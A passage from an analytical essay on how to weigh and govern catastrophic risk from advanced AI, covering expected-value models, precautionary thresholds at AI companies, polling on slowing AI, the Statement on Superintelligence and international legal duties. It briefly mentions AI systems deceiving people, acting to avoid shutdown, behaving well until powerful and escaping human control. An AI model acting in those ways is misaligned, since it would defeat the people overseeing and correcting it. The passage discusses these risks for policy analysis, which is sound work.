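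Jones also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds a pause for safety work and growth that doesn't depend on AI, and both additions weaken the case for accepting high risks. Jones acknowledges that his model also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse, and they would want lower cut-offs.

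### How much to spend on reducing the risk

How much to spend on making AI safer may be a more practical question than whether to use it at all. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically assign to a life. At that price, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average yearly output per person of about $85,000. Like Shulman and Thornley, he reaches a large figure without counting future generations.

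But people should pay that much only if the money removes the whole risk. In his main example, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time, and spending could remove at most half of it. After allowing for age and discounting, he values the removable half at about 60 per cent of a year's GDP. He also assumes that spending one entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The first dollar then buys about

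0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

dollars' worth of safety, where 10 is the number of years. Later dollars buy less, and the best level of spending turns out to be 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade.

If the original risk were 0.1 per cent, the first dollar would buy only about 30 cents' worth of safety, and it would be best to spend nothing. The experts' 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, under rapid progress, would mean a 1 per cent chance of death for each person if the catastrophe killed everyone, but only 0.1 per cent if it killed a tenth of humanity. On Jones's main assumptions, the same forecast could therefore justify spending either about a sixth of GDP or nothing, depending on how it defines catastrophe.

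Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations. In another third it was zero, usually because the risk was small and the money did little to reduce it. The conclusion that society should spend more than it does now seems fairly robust, but the 8.1 per cent figure doesn't, because it depends on how much spending reduces the risk. Nobody has measured that, so Jones had to assume a range.

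### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly

A society might also use AI in a few places first and see what happens. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may have a disastrous flaw. If disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they suffer continuing damage that increases as the technology becomes more powerful.

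In their illustration, there is initially a 20 per cent chance that the technology has the flaw. If it does, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Every year without one is therefore mildly good news. After 20 quiet years the chance of a flaw falls to

0.2*e*⁻¹ / (0.2*e*⁻¹ + 0.8) ≈ 8.4 per cent,

and after 40 years it falls to about 3.3 per cent.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with that technology after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors using it would be stuck, and that the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, about 3 per cent of sectors should have switched after 20 years and about 77 per cent after 40.

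A better technology can justify slower adoption. If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year, only about 30 per cent of sectors should have switched after 40 years, and full adoption takes almost 60. The damage from a disaster would also grow faster, and a short delay would lose little of the benefit, most of which lies far in the future. The planner in this model maximises expected value, so all the caution comes from option value.

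This is a good argument for keeping AI out of the most sensitive uses at first, such as critical infrastructure. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that companies will adopt AI too quickly if they don't pay for all the damage they might cause, and that temporarily banning its use in the riskiest sectors can help. But they assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. If people discover flaws mainly by using AI, some early adoption would be worth the risk. Society would also learn less from going slowly if a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to do serious harm, because a decade without incidents would then be weak evidence of safety.

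### When delay also costs lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks discussions of AI risk often overlook the dangers of waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

He first considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

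(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

That figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the cut-off would be 33 per cent. Discounting future years by 3 per cent a year would lower the original cut-off to about 44 per cent, because most of the extra centuries would count for very little. Under the formula, a launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people would also be worthwhile if the survivors lived for 1,400 years, since the average lifespan would still rise. Few people would accept such a launch, so life expectancy can't be all that matters.

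Bostrom doesn't actually recommend launching at once, because the real choice includes waiting until AI is safer. Suppose a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fifth each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the improvement in the odds is greater than the chance of dying in the meantime. The best delay depends on how dangerous waiting is:

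| Yearly cost of waiting | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% chance of dying, as Bostrom assumes | 3 years | 10% |
| 0.8% chance of dying, the current world average | 8 years | 3.4% |
| 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 17 years | 0.45% |

Bostrom gets 2.5 per cent a year by spreading deaths evenly over an average remaining life of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. His simplification overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. The last row of the table is for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, so ordinary deaths during the wait don't count and it is worth waiting much longer.

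The online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that Bostrom set that last view aside for future work, and that anyone who wants to know the best date overall would have to consider other factors too. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless treats the paper as a case for rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label is partly unfair, since Bostrom often finds that a pause is best. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he would move quickly until then and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it.

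People also differ in how long they should want to wait. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may have no other chance of a cure, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for better odds. The comparison with surgery leaves out this conflict, because a patient decides only for herself. A launch would also expose the healthy 20-year-old to the risk, like the stranger in the game of Russian roulette.

Delay can also be dangerous if it lets someone less careful get there first. Suppose a careful developer could launch now with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause for a year and halve the risk. A rival would launch with a 10 per cent risk. If the probability that the rival launches during the pause is *r*, the total risk after pausing is

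(1 − *r*) × 1% + *r* × 10% = 1% + 9*r*%.

This exceeds 2 per cent once *r* is above about one in nine. A pause that bound both developers would avoid the problem. However, Bostrom warns that a country might cheat on such an agreement, and that enforcing it might require a powerful system of control. He also worries that a badly timed pause could make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good.

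Sharing safety methods with the rival doesn't always reduce the risk of catastrophe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. A selfish developer that would accept a 10 per cent risk but currently faces 30 per cent might launch if better safety methods brought the risk down to 10 per cent.

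These dangers are a practical example of the paralysis objection, since acting and waiting could both end in catastrophe. Expected-value reasoning can still compare the two options, but the answer depends on how quickly safety research progresses and how likely a rival is to overtake, and there is little evidence about either.

### Acting on what nobody can rule out

Companies have to decide about particular models long before anyone settles these questions. Several have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and have promised stronger safeguards for models that cross them.

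In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with such weapons, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for earlier models. Two months later OpenAI took a similar approach to biological risks with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. In 2026 OpenAI again applied safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous capability.

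This lowers the knowledge condition. The company adds safeguards unless it has good evidence that a model is not dangerous, whereas an ordinary rule would have it wait for evidence of danger. This moves the burden of proof in the direction the Wingspread participants wanted.

As with false alarms about chemicals, the change makes sense when safeguards do much less harm than they could prevent. Suppose they do 1 unit of harm by sometimes blocking legitimate biologists, and prevent an expected 100 units if the model has the capability. They are then worth adding if the probability that it has the capability is above 1 per cent. A company whose testers can only put that probability between zero and 5 per cent should probably add them.

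The same reasoning doesn't justify every precaution. If the precaution were to abandon the model, at a cost of 30, the probability would need to exceed 30 per cent to justify it. A low knowledge condition is therefore easiest to defend when the remedy is mild. The condition also depends on honest and competent testing. A company with poor tests should find it hard to rule anything out, but one that wants to avoid safeguards can decide that a weak test is good enough. Whether companies should make this decision is a separate question.

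Better tests may not show clearly whether an AI system's risk is above or below a threshold. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10 per cent risk of causing catastrophe fails each safety test 10 per cent of the time, and a system with a 20 per cent risk fails 20 per cent of the time. If the risks stayed constant, the first system would have a 59 per cent chance of passing five tests in a row, and the second a 33 per cent chance. Five passes would be strong evidence against an 80 per cent risk, but only weak evidence about whether the risk was above or below 15 per cent.

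### When the probability fits on neither side

This difficulty is much worse for AI consciousness. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) discusses precautions to protect AI systems themselves. McClelland assumes that an AI deserves moral consideration if and only if it is *sentient*, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad. Treating a sentient AI as a mere machine could cause enormous suffering, while protecting a machine that feels nothing would waste resources that could help people or animals.

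Defenders of precaution propose protecting any AI whose probability of sentience is high enough, as long as the measures aren't too burdensome. The philosopher Jonathan Birch describes the threshold as a chance that it would be "irresponsible to ignore". McClelland objects that nobody can estimate the probability well enough to apply the threshold. Researchers disagree about which signs of consciousness matter and whether those signs are evidence of consciousness in a machine. Some think only living things can be conscious. If the threshold were 10 per cent and the best available estimate were between 1 and 40 per cent, a company wouldn't know whether the rule required it to protect the AI.

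McClelland doubts that more research will narrow the range much, because science has made little progress in explaining why anything is conscious. By contrast, a biologist can test whether a model gives useful advice about a pathogen.

A company could apply the rule for dangerous capabilities to sentience and protect any AI whose sentience it can't rule out. McClelland considers a related idea, the *avoidance strategy* of not building an AI if its consciousness is uncertain. He points out that people also disagree about what is uncertain. Some are confident that current language models are not conscious, while others think nobody can be sure. So if the rule covered "possibly sentient" AIs instead of "probably sentient" ones, people would argue about which AIs are possibly sentient.

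McClelland's own solution is to ask whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which is easier to study than whether it is conscious. An AI needs both consciousness and such states to be sentient. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can answer no without knowing whether they are conscious. Similarly, if an AI has no states resembling pleasure or pain, we don't need to settle whether it is conscious to rule out sentience. McClelland recommends not building AI systems that have such states.

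This would make the threshold easier to apply, but if useful AI turns out to need something like pleasure and pain, McClelland's rule would forbid it even if the chance that it was conscious was tiny. He places the burden of proof on critics to show that progress requires such states. Someone who maximises expected value wouldn't need a threshold, because they would weigh the possible suffering against the lost benefits. But they would still need a probability of consciousness, and a range from 1 to 40 per cent could easily be too wide to settle whether they should build the AI. Protections that require little sacrifice, such as letting an AI end an abusive conversation, might be worth having at any probability in that range.

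## Advanced AI: public opinion, companies and governments

An expected-value calculation about advanced AI needs probabilities that nobody has measured. Defenders of the democratic reading instead need to know what citizens want, who now decides for them, and whether the people at risk have any part in the decision. The most detailed polls come from the United States, so they cover only one of the populations at risk.

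### What Americans tell pollsters

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of adults held this view in February 2026, while 19 per cent thought the pace was about right and 2 per cent thought it was too slow. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, reported that October in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), the figures were 64, 27 and 8 per cent. Sixteen per cent of Pew's respondents were unsure, but almost no one was recorded as unsure in the AP-NORC poll, which may explain why more people in it thought the pace was about right.

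CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that September. Most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A government can't tell from these answers what to do, because it can satisfy both wishes only if China slows down too or the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which registered voters had to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, and two in ten chose rapid development.

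People may also want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll in which 33 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. But 65 per cent saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 73 per cent a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. A slower pace might protect people from all three, so majority support for slowing down doesn't necessarily mean that most people want precaution against extinction.

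### How the alternatives change the answer

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either at all or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

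The full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that the 64 per cent includes 30 per cent who answered "never". So only about a third of Americans chose the position that proof of safety would be enough. Respondents had first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. It also said that many researchers thought superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which could have made the danger seem more urgent.

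When the pollsters asked about each policy separately, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. At least 37 per cent therefore supported both. Supporting both can be consistent, since slow development could follow a pause, but the answers don't show which policy these people would choose if they could have only one.

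The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a later survey, from June 2026, in which 1,007 likely American voters had to choose between "guardrails", a "ban" and "no regulation". Guardrails would require companies to take safety measures that prevented people from using AI to make biological weapons and prevented AI from evading human control. The ban would stop anyone from building systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. With no regulation, only users would be responsible for illegal activity.

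| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Support for the same ban fell from 63 to 21 per cent when the alternative was guardrails rather than no regulation. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore each quote an accurate figure that favours their side. However, a majority preferred guardrails to either a ban or no regulation. These comparisons are better evidence of what voters want than a question about a single policy, although the sample came from opt-in online panels.

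The same voters were much more receptive to something like a ban when the question offered no alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". People often agree with a reasonable-sounding statement if nobody mentions a drawback. But voters who chose guardrails over a ban may also have assumed that effective guardrails exist. If nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under human control, a rule requiring companies to do so would stop them from building one. The survey can't show how many people would still prefer guardrails if they knew this.

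The polls also differ on which age group is most worried. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41 per cent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 or over. But in the ABC poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 or over. The questions and samples differed, so both results could be right, but neither is a good basis for claims about what a generation wants.

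### What people think when they know more

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who knew more about what AI can do were more worried. Of those who scored high on a quiz, 79 per cent thought the possibility of extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who scored low.

The quiz partly explains this result, because respondents could earn points by knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so those who had read about these dangers would tend to score well. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, an unusually high 46 per cent supported unrestricted development. They may understand the technology better, or they may work in the industry and benefit from it.

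Citizens' panels could separate the effect of learning about AI from existing differences between people who know more and people who know less, but the few held so far have been small or have had a broader subject. In 2023 the British campaign group Connected by Data recruited 11 members of the public by lot to follow events around the government's AI Safety Summit. This People's Panel on AI called for a global governing body and for citizens to have a central role in British decisions about AI. The panel was too small to represent the country, and it considered AI in general rather than whether to prohibit superintelligence.

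Many Americans would let others decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide, the top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. Gallup (2026) reports that only 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. A government that gave the decision to a scientific body could therefore be following the public's wishes, even though the public would then have less direct control.

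### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would remain until most scientists agree that developers will build such AI "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports building it.

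Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton among the supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* counts five Nobel laureates and describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026, but because they chose to sign, that total can't be used to estimate how many people agree.

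The first condition puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, as the Wingspread participants wanted for other dangerous activities. It matters most when the public is willing to go ahead and scientists are not. Even if a majority wanted to proceed because they hoped for new medicines or feared losing to China, the condition would prevent them from taking a risk that most experts thought unacceptable.

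The second condition makes a difference, and the two readings of precaution conflict, when scientists are satisfied and the public is not. A decision theorist could complain that people would die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, only because others remained afraid. A defender of the democratic reading could answer that a safe and controllable system isn't enough, because it matters who controls it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 65 per cent thought that superhuman AI would concentrate power in whoever created it, and that this was a good reason not to develop it. A perfectly controllable system could make that problem worse, and computer scientists have no special authority over how much power a company should have.

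Scientific consensus and public approval address different problems. If the only concern were an accident that killed everyone, scientific consensus might be enough, provided people could trust the scientists. But if the public must also accept new distributions of wealth and power, it needs a separate say. Public approval alone would be weaker protection, since a company could win it with advertising or a misleading safety report. It would make sense to seek scientific consensus first, so that people knew what they were approving.

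Both conditions are vague. In the earlier example, nine out of ten experts thought catastrophe very unlikely, which is arguably a broad consensus, but the tenth was so worried that the average estimate was about 5 per cent. Scientists might also agree that someone could build superintelligence safely without agreeing that the companies will, which depends on competition, management and law. The signatories don't specify how strong public support must be, or which country's public must give it.

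Governments would also need to decide when the prohibition began to apply. They can't wait until a system outperforms everyone, because the system they meant to prohibit would already exist. A rule based on training methods or computing power could apply earlier, but it would also stop some systems that were not superintelligent. That would make it more like the AI Policy Institute's ban, which only 21 per cent of voters preferred to guardrails.

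### Who sets the acceptable level of risk now

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which precautions to take. They write the thresholds for dangerous capabilities described earlier, test their own models and decide which safeguards are sufficient. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to a vetted group of organisations working on cyber defence, because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. This may well have been a sensible precaution, but the public had no vote on it, and would have had none on a general release either.

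Competition can also change a company's standards. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even so, the least careful developer could influence how much protection everyone gets.

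The Los Angeles Times reports that some leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Outside evaluators could catch a company breaking its own rules, but they wouldn't make those rules more democratic.

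The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar limitation. Donald Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it after the calls for a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary. An elected president's participation gives it some democratic standing, but Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. He described the document as a "constitution" under which companies would police themselves.

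European officials have more power. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, fine their developers and, if necessary, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But companies that sign the accompanying code of practice still write their own criteria for deciding whether a model's most serious risks are acceptable, and the Commission supervises how they apply them.

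In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of powerful models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. The next year he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, follow what they publish and report serious safety incidents. New York has adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act.

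| Arrangement | Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | Who can enforce the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company | The company |
| White House accord | The company | Nobody, by law |
| EU rules | The company, under the Commission's supervision | The Commission, within the EU |
| California's SB 53 | The company, in a published document | The state, through fines |

This is nearly the reverse of the older legal cases, where political bodies set the acceptable level of risk. The judges in *Pfizer* thought scientific expertise was not a sufficient basis for exercising public power. A company that decides how much danger everyone should face has similar expertise, no better democratic credentials, and a financial interest in the answer.

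A defender of the companies could reply that legislatures could take over but have chosen not to. This reply would be stronger if legislators had openly debated whether anyone may build superintelligence and then voted to allow it. In *Kalkar*, the German judges held that parliament must make the basic decision about nuclear energy, though others could settle the details. Laws on how companies should report their risks don't clearly amount to such a decision.

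### Are governments already obliged to act?

The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues think the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, and that the alarm among AI experts is enough to establish a threat of "serious or irreversible damage". They also rely on the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as not to kill them. The United Nations Human Rights Committee expects states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* it considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to protect people from hazards such as reservoirs and rubbish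 tips. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the danger from AI and supervise the private companies that create it.

Several steps in this argument are open to dispute. The WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide in *EC-Hormones* whether precaution was part of general international law, and some lawyers think it applies only to the environment. The Human Rights Committee explicitly endorsed the principle only when discussing environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. The principle may also permit governments to act without requiring them to. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing a 2011 opinion from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which linked precaution to states' duty to take care when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". That opinion concerned seabed mining, so a court would have to extend it a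 long way to cover AI.

The argument may be stronger if it relies mainly on the right to life, because then it doesn't matter whether precaution is a general principle. A claimant would still have to convince a court that an AI catastrophe is reasonably foreseeable. That is harder to show than the danger of a reservoir flooding a village, because experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control at all. A court might find it easier to accept that governments must prevent AI from helping someone make a biological weapon.

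Druzin and colleagues also argue that no purpose could make AI development proportionate if the unintended result were extinction. This is maximin reasoning. Almost nobody would accept extinction in exchange for a new medicine, but that doesn't establish whether a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would be too high.

Even winning completely in court would leave most of the policy undecided. Courts usually let states choose how to protect life, and Druzin and colleagues don't specify what form AI regulation should take. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty at issue. A government might therefore meet its obligation with licences and inspections, without going as far as the Statement on Superintelligence.

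The procedural part of the duty may be the most useful. In *Tătar v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to private and family life because the authorities had not seriously evaluated an industrial danger or informed the public about it. Similar duties for AI would give citizens the information they need to object, without judges having to calculate the chance of extinction.

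### When governments choose speed

The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues discuss, argues that regulators should postpone rules aimed at existential risk from AI until they know more, because the benefits of AI are substantial and certain while experts disagree about the risk. This is a reasonable use of option value if regulators will learn enough before the danger arises, but it is much less persuasive if the first clear evidence would be a system that nobody could stop.

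Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Voters elected him, which gives his position some authority on the democratic reading. Defenders of that reading can't consistently praise the German parliament for closing reactors after public opinion changed and dismiss an elected government whenever it prefers speed.

An election covers many issues at once, so voters may not want the AI policy of the president they elected. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. But a poll doesn't give respondents the president's authority, and answering it doesn't require them to accept a slower economy or a stronger China. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43 per cent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, so some voters would probably object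 to a slowdown once they saw its effects.

Democracy depends on voters being able to change their minds. A new government can repeal a bad tax, but later majorities may be unable to undo a decision to permit a superintelligence that escapes control. This gives supporters of democracy a reason to demand more than an ordinary majority, or at least an explicit vote, before anyone takes an irreversible step, but not a reason to slow down every AI product.

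Precaution can also threaten democracy. A government that enforced a prohibition would have to know who owned large numbers of specialised chips and how they used them. The AI Policy Institute mentions licences for this hardware, restrictions on access to models, and control over data centres' power and networks. Officials who believe extinction is possible could use the same powers to spy on competitors, censor research or keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

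Frightened citizens might accept all of this. Eighty-six per cent of the institute's respondents wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, but the pollsters didn't ask who should control it. A legislature could reduce the danger by limiting emergency powers to the largest computing facilities, making the powers expire unless it renewed them, and letting courts review their use. It should also apply the rules to the government's own laboratories, since banning only private development would rid the government of a competitor but leave the risk in place.

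### People without a vote

If an AI system built in California killed everyone, about 96 per cent of the victims would be non-Americans, who have no vote in American elections. They might also benefit less from AI. In Pew's June survey, 51 per cent of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

Suppose that successful AI would be worth 10 units to each American and 2 to each person elsewhere, and that everyone would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Americans would gain on average if the probability of catastrophe were below about 1 per cent, but other people only if it were below about 0.2 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, each American could expect to gain about 5 units and each foreigner to lose about 3. An American majority could therefore approve a project that most of the world had good reason to refuse.

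An analyst who counted everyone equally would reject the project too. Using expected value would protect people who are left out of a national vote, but it would give them no power to stop the project. International law may give them a little power. Druzin and colleagues cite the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has held that a state can be responsible for significant damage that activities on its territory cause abroad. Holding a state responsible afterwards is useless if nobody survives to make a claim, so the duty to prevent harm matters more. In the *MOX Plant* case, a tribunal ordered Britain and Ireland to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant near the Irish Sea. Other countries could demand similar cooperation over AI.

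Americans are fairly open to international cooperation. The AI Policy Institute's survey told respondents that agreements on shared safety standards could slow American companies while China continued without restrictions. After reading this, 55 per cent supported working with other countries on such standards and 26 per cent were opposed. But shared standards need not give other countries a veto, and negotiators might agree only on rules that the leading companies already follow.

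Other governments can also influence companies by restricting access to their markets. The European Commission could keep a model out of Europe, and a company that wanted European customers might make it safer everywhere. This is useful protection against a dangerous product, but it does little for Europeans if a system escapes control during training in California, before it is offered for sale.
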